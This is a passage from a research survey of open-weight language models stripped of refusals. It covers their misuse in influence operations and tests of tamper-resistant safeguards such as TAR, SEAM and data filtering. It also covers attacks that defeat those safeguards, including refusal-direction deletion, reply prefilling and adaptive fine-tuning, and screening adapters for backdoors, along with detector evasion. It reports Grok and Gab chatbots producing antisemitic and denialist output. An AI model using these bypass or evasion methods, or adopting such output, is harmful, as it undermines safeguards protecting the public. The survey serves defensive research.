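Labels are unreliable because uploaders write their own. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models they had classed as lacking safeguards. On average, these models answered 69% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. Sokhansanj (2025), whose census 10a Labs summarises, got a similar figure of 74%. A model advertised as unrestricted may therefore still decline a quarter or more of harmful requests. However, one altered GLM-5.3 refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to its maker's own tests.

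Undercounts are harder to estimate than overcounts. A keyword search will miss a model if someone has merged a harmful adapter into it and given it an innocuous name. 10a Labs relied on one pass by a language model and did not check a sample by hand, so its totals could be too high or too low.

Most of the entries concern refusals rather than values. Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions for stated purposes, and a model could have more than one.

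| Stated purpose | Models |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted content in general | 5,056 |
| Sexual or other adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 |

The last row is the closest to value steering and makes up 2% of the total, but a model that writes abuse on request does not necessarily produce it unprompted.

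Many users have lawful reasons to want fewer refusals. Novelists write about violence, security teams attack their own systems, and adults may read erotica. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine" and does nothing else. This describes the technique fairly but leaves out who is using the model. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made the technique possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn.

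Software built on these models is better evidence of use than uploads. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend a model without safeguards. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. 10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards, and the rest as ambiguous. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues had found 229 such applications and judged only 14 (6%) to be malicious, all for adult role-play or stories. The share may have risen, but these figures can't establish a trend because two security professionals made the earlier judgements and a language model made the later ones.

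New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the one-command removal tool came out, and 10a Labs links the increase to software that made it easy to install and run any open model at home. If so, the trouble of running a model had been holding people back, and an extra thousand uploads would have made little difference to them.

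### The market in image adapters

Adapters are far more common for image generators than for language models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied a site where people share modified image models. They counted 34,439 models tagged by their makers as depicting a celebrity, about ten times the number of original language models in 10a Labs' census, which covered a period of similar length. At least 80% were LoRAs. Users downloaded all these models almost 15 million times in total between November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of about 430 times each.

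The LoRA in this case adapts the image model to generate one person's face. Makers reported using as few as 20 photographs, and a tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a 24-gigabyte graphics card that fits in a home computer. Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a separate set of popular models from two sites by hand. Of the 2,083 that imitated a real person, 96% depicted women. They found no sign that any of these people had consented. It is less certain how many of the adapters are used for sexual images, because the researchers did not generate any pictures and the site forbids sexual images of real people. Under 1% of the celebrity models carried an explicit tag such as "nude", while 14.5% carried the tag "sexy". Makers have an obvious reason to avoid explicit tags, so the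 tags probably understate how many models are meant for sexual images.

Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a celebrity model, a small group uploaded many, including one person who uploaded 975, while almost half uploaded exactly one. Money earned on the site does not explain the uploads, since tips for all these models came to about $1,500. A better base model did seem to matter. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a new open image model came out, and by December 44% of the LoRAs for it in the researchers' sample depicted real people.

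Nothing comparable to the image market exists for language models, probably because the tasks differ. An image model of that period had not been trained on pictures of most private individuals, and no written description would let it reproduce a face, so each victim required a separate adapter. A chatbot's training data already includes the way fascists and conspiracy theorists talk, so a sentence of instructions is often enough to make it imitate one. People also need to remove a model's refusals only once. The image market therefore shows how quickly ordinary people will make and share adapters when they have no easier method, but it is a poor guide to how many ideological adapters to expect.

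### People who altered a language model

The best-known early case was partly a stunt. In June 2022, a YouTuber who covers machine learning trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for racism. This steered the model's values by changing its own weights, without a steering module. Bots running the model then posted on the same board about 15,000 times in one day. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, eventually blocked downloads of it. The bots' effect on anyone's views is unknown, and their readers had already chosen to visit a board full of such posts.

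Lin and colleagues describe a clearer example of an ideological adapter, a chatbot on GitHub that imitates Adolf Hitler. Its maker trained a LoRA on Hitler's speeches, books and letters and attached it to a model with only 410 million weights. The researchers gave the chatbot 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred. It answered nearly all of them, whereas two ordinary models refused more than 90%. This comparison doesn't isolate the adapter's effect, because the base model had no safety training and would probably have answered too. Lin and colleagues also don't report that the chatbot had any effect on the public.

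The most serious case is CopyCop, a Russian influence network that publishes false stories on websites posing as local news outlets. Recorded Future, a company that tracks such operations, attributes more than 300 new sites in 2025 to the network in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The company thinks an American living in Moscow very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The GRU reportedly helps pay for the computers that run the network's language models.

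According to Recorded Future, those models are likely to be versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and no refusals, running on the network's own servers. The evidence is circumstantial. The operator said publicly that he used an "uncensored" Llama, and a television interview showed his code calling software that runs models locally. A login page for such software appeared on a server linked to him. One article also contained leftover model output that gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. The evidence for the particular versions is weaker, since it depends on their popularity and on that cutoff date, which models often get wrong.

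CopyCop's operator also wanted value steering. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he complained that no good model existed for promoting Russian news and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on. Recorded Future documents CopyCop's use of a model without refusals to rewrite other outlets' articles, presumably under written instructions about the slant. It does not establish that the operator ever trained a model to promote Russian news.

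The network's stories do reach people. Recorded Future routinely places them at levels three and four of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads, with at least one earlier case at level five. But the altered model accounts for little of this reach, because the stories that spread were mostly forged documents, staged interviews and faked videos, which people probably prepared and friendly influencers then promoted. The network mainly used the model to fill its websites with ordinary-looking news. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried one of the network's own stories or attracted any mention on social media.

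Recorded Future thinks the altered models were a handicap, because removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. The operators published articles with the model's comments still attached, and they seem to have struggled to get properly formatted output. That would fit Halloran's finding that a trained adapter could badly damage instruction-following, although his direct edits did not. But small unaltered models also make these mistakes, so carelessness would explain the evidence equally well.

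### Operators who needed only instructions or an account

Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched dozens of chatbots in early 2024, including one that played Hitler. Wired reported that some of them denied or cast doubt on the Holocaust. Users then got the default chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, which told it to believe that the Holocaust was exaggerated, that climate change was a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged. Gab may also have fine-tuned the models, but the instructions alone could account for these views. It is unknown how many users the chatbots persuaded.

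In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in reply to ordinary users. xAI blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions that had been live for about 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not at fault. The change added instructions not to fear offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI withdrew the instructions and deleted many of the posts, and a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked.

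xAI's explanation suited the company, since a bad instruction is easier to fix than a bad model, and outsiders could not test it. It is still plausible, but the model probably contributed too, because the same instructions might have had much less effect on a model with firmer safety training. A few sentences of instructions put extremist text in front of a very large audience, which no known adapter has done.

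The covert campaigns of 2026 used even simpler means. On October 8, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned Russian and Iranian accounts that used ordinary ChatGPT for propaganda. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators set up a sham research centre on relations between India and Latin America. They hired local staff, who apparently did not know whom they worked for and who did most of the published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

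The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the letters to editors. They also used it to write batches of social media comments, but these got little attention.

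OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6, apparently on the same scale that Recorded Future applied to CopyCop. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that they were the first campaigns OpenAI considered high-impact. Operators with a stock chatbot therefore did at least as well as CopyCop usually does with its altered models, though this isn't a controlled comparison. In all three cases, the reach came mainly from people and publications. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Stories placed in established media also travelled further than those spread by fake accounts.

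In June OpenAI also described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In August it banned Russian accounts promoting a supposed expert institute, whose website contained copied academic work and a national sovereignty index that favored Russia. The Russian campaign was elaborate but seems to have reached few people.

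Stock models do sometimes refuse harmful requests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). The same person had also asked it to edit progress reports on other covert operations. Much of the work in an influence campaign is harmless-looking, such as editing and translation, and a model that evaluates each request separately has little basis for refusing it.

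### Whether adapters are the tool of choice

The record does not show that adapters are the preferred way to give a chatbot harmful values. The only clear example of an ideological adapter is the Hitler imitation, which has no known victims. Gab and xAI controlled their own chatbots and could give them any instructions. The Russian and Iranian operators did not need to change the model's outlook, because they chose the stories themselves and wanted help writing them.

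Adapters are more widely used for removing refusals, though this may be changing. Only 562 of the models in Lin and colleagues' census came with a description of how they were trained. Of those, 492 used LoRA or a variant that needs less memory, and 27 used full fine-tuning. Trained models answered 78% of harmful requests, and directly edited models answered a similar share, 68%. But according to 10a Labs, the one-command tool, which edits the weights directly, produced 54% of all new originals in early 2026. A user who wants a model without refusals can now download a finished copy, and has little reason to train an adapter or edit the weights.

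Once a model lacks safeguards, developers do much of the remaining steering with written prompts. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators built on such models. In the cases it examined, the developers had supplied the malicious purpose through prompts, connections to other software and interface design, without modifying the model any further.

Commercial services combine the two approaches. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on models without safeguards, and 71% of these also offered ordinary or closed models. One erotic role-play service, which had more than 14,000 active users and had hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse, ran on two models without safeguards under new names. Its more expensive plans, which cost up to $99.99 a month, also included access to GPT-4. Another company commissioned a model without refusals and sells access to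 uncensored models from $0.20 per million input tokens, so its customers don't need to handle weights or adapters.

Criminals seem to discuss altered models less than the number of these models would suggest. Lin and colleagues narrowed 16,106 listings on three underground forums to 32 that involved such models. Twenty advertised finished applications, and in the other twelve experienced users explained how to build one at home. However, forum posts show only a small part of criminal activity, and someone with a working model has no need to advertise it.

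Adapters could be much more common in covert work than the known cases suggest. OpenAI finds people who misuse ChatGPT because it can examine every conversation on its own service, but it can't see how people use models that run elsewhere. Recorded Future identified CopyCop's models only because the operator gave interviews and left the models' remarks in published articles, and a more careful group would have done neither. The absence of cases is better evidence about open distribution. Unlike image adapters, ideological adapters don't appear in the repositories in large numbers, as they should if they were popular with the public.

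An operator has most to gain from altering a model when a stock one refuses the task or when the provider might close the account. Both apply to CopyCop, whose operator complained of Western bias in commercial models and whose sponsors could expect a ban. Its move to private servers took it out of any provider's reach, with some loss of quality that should shrink as open models improve. Better detection by providers may also push more propagandists onto private servers, so providers would find fewer cases even though the number of campaigns had not fallen.

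## Tests of safeguards built into open weights

A developer can't monitor or recall the copies of an open model, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Ordinary refusal training provides very little, since removing it can take minutes and a few dollars. To make protection last longer, some researchers train models to resist harmful retraining. Others make harmful retraining ruin the model, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

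These studies mostly measure the size of an attack in fine-tuning steps. In one step, the training software processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then repeats a cycle. The training software copies the model, runs a short harmful retraining on the copy, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would leave a safer copy. Formally, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

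λ₁ × (average harm of the model after a simulated attack on θ) + λ₂ × (damage to ordinary ability)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. The second term combines the model's error on harmless text with a penalty for letting its activations on that text drift from their starting values.

An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of each original weight through all 64 steps of the simulated attack. TAR simplifies this by treating the change that the attack makes as a fixed amount. It works out which way the attacked copy should move and moves the original the same way.

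The results depended heavily on the definition of harm. An earlier approach tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so the attacker only had to keep training. They had more success rewarding the attacked copy for spreading its probability as evenly as it could over the possible next tokens, which eventually held the simulated attacker back for the whole attack.

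Tests of the method used Llama 3 8B and multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but not the hazardous knowledge itself, and random guessing would score 25%. Up to 26 different attacks retrained the model, by default for 500 steps, in an attempt to restore the knowledge.

| Subject | Score with no defence | Score with TAR, after the attacks | Loss on other subjects |
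|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

In biology, the attacked model's score recovered to 61% even with the best of four rival methods, so TAR was a large improvement. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 11 points, and a developer who accepted that loss to protect one subject would have trouble getting anyone to use the model.

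TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the defended model complied with 63.9% of harmful test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR's resistance varied when the attacker trained an adapter instead of the whole model. This weakness matters because adapters cost attackers less to train.

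Simulating attacks is slow, and later work has tried to speed it up. *AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, presented at a 2026 conference, replaces the simulated retraining with a second network, the attacker, which uses the model's activations on a harmful request to produce a malicious LoRA in one pass. The attacker and the model train in turns, with the attacker learning to produce more damaging LoRAs and the model learning to stay safe with them attached. A separate training phase without the attacker's LoRAs preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

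Sanyal and colleagues tried this on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights. They report up to 27.4% more robustness than earlier defences, with a loss of ability below 0.5%. If the loss is really that small, the method avoids TAR's worst drawback. However, their 52 attacks include ordinary jailbreak prompts as well as changes to the weights, so the overall robustness figure only partly measures tamper resistance.

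### Making harmful retraining wreck the model

Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models in 2023. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) developed the idea for large language models in a method called SEAM. SEAM lets the attacker make progress but is designed to make the model useless in the process.

The method relies on the gradient of the model's error, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises that error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Let a be the gradient of the error on harmful examples and b the gradient of the error on ordinary tasks. A training step of size η on harmful examples changes the weights by −ηa, which changes the ordinary error by approximately −η(a·b). Training on harmful examples therefore makes the model better at ordinary tasks when a and b point in similar directions (a·b > 0), and worse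 at them when a and b point in opposite directions (a·b < 0).

For instance, let a be (2, 1), b be (−2, −1) and η be 0.1. The product a·b is −5, so one step lowers the harmful error by about 0.5 and raises the ordinary error by the same amount.

SEAM trains the model to make the two gradients as nearly opposite as possible. It also raises the model's error on harmful answers in advance, so an attacker has to train the model further and damages it more in the process. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests as well, which Wang and colleagues found was also the best way to keep its ordinary abilities stable. Calculating exactly how to make the gradients more opposed would require a matrix with one row and one column for every weight, so they estimate it by comparing gradients at slightly different settings of the weights.

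SEAM's developers tested it on five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using attacks that varied in learning rate and in the number of harmful examples, including attacks with LoRA. They report that weak attacks left the model almost harmless and strong ones made it collapse, while users could still fine-tune it for legitimate tasks. SEAM may reduce ordinary ability more than they suggest. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied SEAM to Llama 3.1 8B with different training data, and the model's score on the academic exam MMLU fell from 68% to 63%. With TAR, it fell to 47%.

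There are two reasons to be cautious about self-destruction as a safeguard. First, the harmful examples in Wang and colleagues' attacks came from the same public collection as those used to train SEAM, so the attacks were very easy to anticipate. Second, the collapse sets an attacker back only briefly, because an attacker who ruins one copy still has the original file and can start again with gentler settings.

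### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and SEAM both start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if a model never learns it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on the same data without documents about dangerous biology. All the models had the usual training objective of predicting the next token, and only the text differed.

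The filter has two stages. Software first checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the relevant biology. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then processes the rest and removes those it labels dangerous. This pipeline used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The strictest version left out the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.

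O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the finished models the missing biology, using adapters and full fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. The filtered models showed no loss in scores for general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

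These results come from small and rather weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the standard biology questions right, and they never trained any of the models to chat. The experiment can't rule out that a far more capable model could work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so it can't protect models that are already public.

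Filtering failed most clearly when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models then answered very well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped, but combining retraining with the passage defeated every defence they tried. They point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

They also tried to misinform models, rather than just keep them ignorant, by training them on false biology. This brought no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

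### Tests by other researchers

Developers often report that these defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other people test them, the best result is several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

One reason for the gap is that the results are fragile. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used several case studies to show that a safeguard can look much more durable than it is. Small changes to the test that weren't designed as clever attacks, such as reshuffling the examples or reformatting the prompts, could be enough to make a safeguard fail. An attacker using different software might have broken the safeguard without knowing it was there.

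Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models more systematically, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, running 40 trials with different settings for each kind. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, which excluded models that had merely become incoherent. For every model, at least one attack worked. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how compliant, specific and convincing a harmful answer is, the most harmful attack on each model scored above 0.74.

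TAR was one of the five defences. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that TAR's developers had published, so a poor reproduction can't explain its failure. But their benchmark scored answers to harmful requests, where TAR had always been weaker, so the failure doesn't contradict the results on biology and chemistry.

*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) tested defences against an attacker who knows about the defence and plans around it. Security researchers have long considered this the proper standard, because many defences against other attacks on AI passed fixed tests and then failed against attackers who adapted. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences and tested six. Harmful answers increased in every case, by 0.20 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and general ability barely fell. Results varied widely between runs for one combination of model and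 defence, but were fairly consistent for the others.

They argue that the defences failed because each controls only a limited region around the released weights, or a particular path out of it. The harmful ability is still in the model, and other paths lead to it. They expect the same to be true of TAR and SEAM, which they surveyed but did not test.

In their main results, Zloczower and colleagues compare each model before and after the attack, not with a model that had undergone an ordinary attack of equal length, so it is hard to tell how much the attacker gained from knowing the defence. They also tried a second attack on one of the six defences, using harmful retraining that was ordinary except for its pace. Harmful answers rose by 0.64 to 0.71, though one of the three models lost almost 8 points of general ability.

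### Attacks that need no training

Kuo and colleagues noticed that TAR and SEAM both guard against retraining, but an attacker can remove refusals without retraining the model. They tried deleting the refusal direction and supplying the start of the model's reply, separately and together. On Llama 3.1 8B, deletion was much more effective than supplying the start of the reply. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests before and after deletion.

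| Test set | Ordinary chat model | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise the effect across all the models they tested as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, although TAR started at 29% on HarmBench. SEAM gave almost no protection, which makes sense because its trap depends on the attacker following a gradient, and deleting a direction doesn't involve one.

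These rates overstate what a single edited version achieves, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as successful if any of them answered it. With one version chosen in advance, the rates for SEAM were 58%, 84% and 8%. But people who run their own copy can make as many versions as they like, and ten well-chosen versions recovered most of the effect.

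TAR did better, but its figures are less certain. The study reports 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench in one part, but 68% and 77% in another, for what should be the same search. TAR had also lowered this model's MMLU score by 20 points, and a model that has lost that much knowledge may give fewer harmful answers simply because it gives fewer good answers overall.

Kuo and colleagues propose a partial fix that borrows TAR's idea, though they don't present it as a solution. During training, the software deletes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that a copy edited this way would be worse at writing harmful answers. On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, this reduced the success rate of deletion from 93% to 49% but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0% to 11%. On Llama 3.1 8B, combining the fix with TAR reduced the success rate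 of harmful retraining from 77% to 43% and that of deletion from 99% to 67%, compared with the unprotected model.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes the same case with different models, including a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard and SafeLM, which got its safety training during pretraining. Combining malicious instructions with a prepared opening substantially increased harmful answers, as did deleting refusal. The paper recommends testing a model against changes to its prompts, activations and weights before release, since an attacker will presumably start with whichever requires the fewest resources.

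### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Refusal training leaves the answers in the model, so a handful of examples or a single direction can undo it. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. If the knowledge is missing from the model, someone who wants to restore it has to supply the facts, because training the model to comply with one request does not teach it the answer to another.

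A steering vector of 4,096 numbers can stop a model from refusing, but it can't hold the contents of several thousand scientific papers. An adapter can hold more, and O'Brien and colleagues used LoRA adapters in some of their attacks, but the attacker still has to find the papers.

Zloczower and colleagues similarly conjecture, based on the failures, that an adaptive attacker can unlock any ability still in the released model, so lasting protection may require removing the ability altogether. They are pessimistic about this because earlier attempts made models less useful and did not always last. O'Brien and colleagues' results are more encouraging on both usefulness and durability, at least for one narrow subject. Their result is the most impressive, but other researchers have challenged it least, because none of the outside tests described above included their filtered models.

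### Why filtering knowledge does not filter values

A model can produce hateful or deceptive text without rare facts. Writing abuse about a group requires only the group's name and a general idea of contempt, and deceiving someone requires only having the right answer and giving a different one. A model can learn these things from history books, novels, court reports, warnings about fraud and most writing that argues against prejudice. Filtering all of this from the training data would leave the model with very little information about people.

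Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data, trained models on the rest, and then gave them ordinary safety training. Some prompt attacks worked better on these models than on models trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues further tested Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

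O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but not for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues had earlier offered a related explanation, that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. Both explanations are speculative, as O'Brien and colleagues say of theirs. Neither experiment tested malicious characters like those that emergent misalignment produces.

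Work on such characters supports the same conclusion, however, since GPT-4o had its "misaligned persona" feature before anyone trained it to misbehave. A model trained on a lot of fiction already contains bad characters, so an attacker only has to make one more prominent.

The cost of the attacker's data also differs. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology documents and test questions from a larger collection that also covers chemistry and computer security and cost more than $200,000 to create. A hundred slanted answers, which a chatbot can write in a few minutes, were enough to shift a model's politics across several topics.

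None of the studies in this section tested whether a defence prevents value steering. They measured what a model knows about dangerous subjects or how often it complies with harmful requests, and a model could do well on both measures while recommending cruelty in its ordinary advice. Researchers could test for this without much difficulty by training the defended models on harmful medical advice, asking them the open-ended questions used to detect emergent misalignment, and comparing the results with an undefended model's.

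TAR could in principle be applied to values, since it works with any behaviour that a developer can demonstrate with examples and score. SEAM would probably be harder to apply, because it needs harmful examples that pull the weights in a different direction from ordinary ones, and the economics answers that shifted GPT-4.1's politics looked like ordinary economics answers. A model designed to collapse when trained on such answers would also collapse for an economics teacher who trained it for honest purposes. The developer would also have to decide which opinions to protect, and many users of open models want to change a model's opinions for good reasons.

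### The case for raising the cost

Defenders of this research reply that a breakable safeguard can still be worthwhile if it increases the money and skill an attacker needs. Qi and colleagues accept that aim but warn against relying on current methods to achieve it.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $70 at $2 an hour per processor, the rate implied by Anthropic's spending on GLM-5.3. They think the main obstacle is the training data, which could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert work, and more for material that is actually dangerous. They say nobody yet knows how good the data would have to be.

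Tamirisa and colleagues also argue that a better safeguard might reduce a developer's legal liability, even if some attackers get past it. Developers in the United States have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and it is easy to foresee that people will strip the refusals from an open model.

The economic argument is weak when applied to refusals, because only the first attacker has to pay to remove them. Raising the price of removal from $3 to $3,000 would delay the first altered copy but do little to reduce how many people end up with one.

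The argument is stronger for knowledge that filtering kept out of the model. The first person to restore it would need access to dangerous documents and the expertise to select them. Someone with both has less use for the model and perhaps more reason to stay quiet. Filtering also protects against accidental removal of the safeguard, because harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals, did not restore the missing biology knowledge.

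## Tests of adapter screening, and the rules set by hosts and governments

A safeguard inside the weights can't stop people from altering their own copy of a model, but many users of altered models get them from someone else. The site that hosts an altered model can inspect it before users download it, and a government can regulate the site, the uploader or the original developer. An adapter is easier to inspect than a full model because its file contains only the changes.

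### Reading an adapter's aim from its weights

The obvious way to test an adapter is to attach it to its model and ask the model questions. This takes computing time for every upload, and it misses any behaviour that the questions don't provoke. Some researchers have therefore tried to judge adapters from their weights alone, without running the model.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 LoRA adapters for one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Paul trained ten on answers that human raters had preferred. Eight were trained to prefer the more harmful of two answers and six to prefer the less helpful one, in both cases by direct preference optimisation with the raters' choices reversed. Paul made another ten by converting steering vectors into adapters without training, and the remaining four came from a pilot.

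The change that a LoRA makes to a matrix breaks down into a few independent directions, each with a size. Paul recorded the sizes, how evenly they were spread, and how closely the directions matched those of an average harmless adapter. A simple classifier trained on these measurements from 23 adapters correctly labelled all 11 others as harmless or altered. Another classifier distinguished, without a mistake, adapters trained towards harm from those trained to be unhelpful.

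These perfect scores come from very small tests. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters used five test files. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. A bigger problem is that Paul trained the harmless adapters by a different method from the harmful ones, so the classifier could have done well by detecting the training method alone. A fairer test would include harmless adapters made by preference optimisation on the raters' real choices.

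The classifier's score is related to how adapters behave, but only coarsely. On 330 harmful requests, the adapters trained towards harm complied 26.6% of the time on average and the harmless ones 11.2%. Across 24 adapters, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. But nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between the two groups. The unhelpful adapters also scored close to 1, although they complied with only 15.3% of the requests. A host that used this score would reject them as dangerous when they were mainly unhelpful.

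When trained only on preference-trained adapters, the classifier failed completely on adapters made from steering vectors, rating every one of them less suspicious than every preference-trained adapter. This failure is hard to interpret because the steering adapters made the model produce gibberish. A small judge model labeled 99% of the gibberish unsafe, while GPT-4o judged none of 300 replies harmful. Paul also examined only two of the matrices in each layer, and direct edits that remove refusals usually change others, so a screen built this way could miss the method used to make most new refusal-free models.

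### Finding hidden triggers

An adapter may also contain a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular word, phrase or style appears in the prompt. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by asking the model questions, so reading the adapter's weights has a clear advantage here.

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test, on 13,300 adapters, some clean and some with backdoors, covering several models, training methods and kinds of trigger. Its detector combines an adapter's changes to every layer into one large block of numbers and passes it to a small neural network, which labels the adapter clean or backdoored. The detector was 98% to 100% accurate on adapters like those it had trained on, and 100 training adapters were enough to reach 97%. The best earlier method applicable to open-ended text scored 51%, about the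 same as guessing.

Accuracy often fell when the detector met something new.

| What the detector trained on | Accuracy on the same kind | Accuracy on an unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of trigger | 98–100% | 50–64%, with one exception at 95% |
| Three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 90–95% |
| Ordinary LoRAs | 100% | 99–100% on three close variants, 50% on a fourth |

In the last case the detector was worse than the 50% suggests, because it ranked the clean adapters as more suspicious than the backdoored ones. Paul found the same kind of reversal. Varied training data helps, but a host can't collect examples of tricks nobody has used yet.

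A model with matrices of a different size needs a new detector. Sun and colleagues got good results by shrinking adapters from different models to a common size, but they say performance on unknown models needs more work. New open models appear every few weeks, and a host would have to make new sets of clean and backdoored adapters for many of them.

Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who know the detector well enough to train a copy and adjust a backdoored adapter until it passes. With strong adjustments every adapter passed, but the trigger then worked about 46% of the time instead of nearly always. They consider this a major loss for the attacker. It looks tolerable, though, because the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97% in the same test, so a user would notice nothing wrong.

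Someone who suspects that an adapter contains a backdoor can try to remove it by mixing in the original model's weights and retraining on a small set of clean examples. This cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to about 7%, close to the 5% expected without a backdoor, and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

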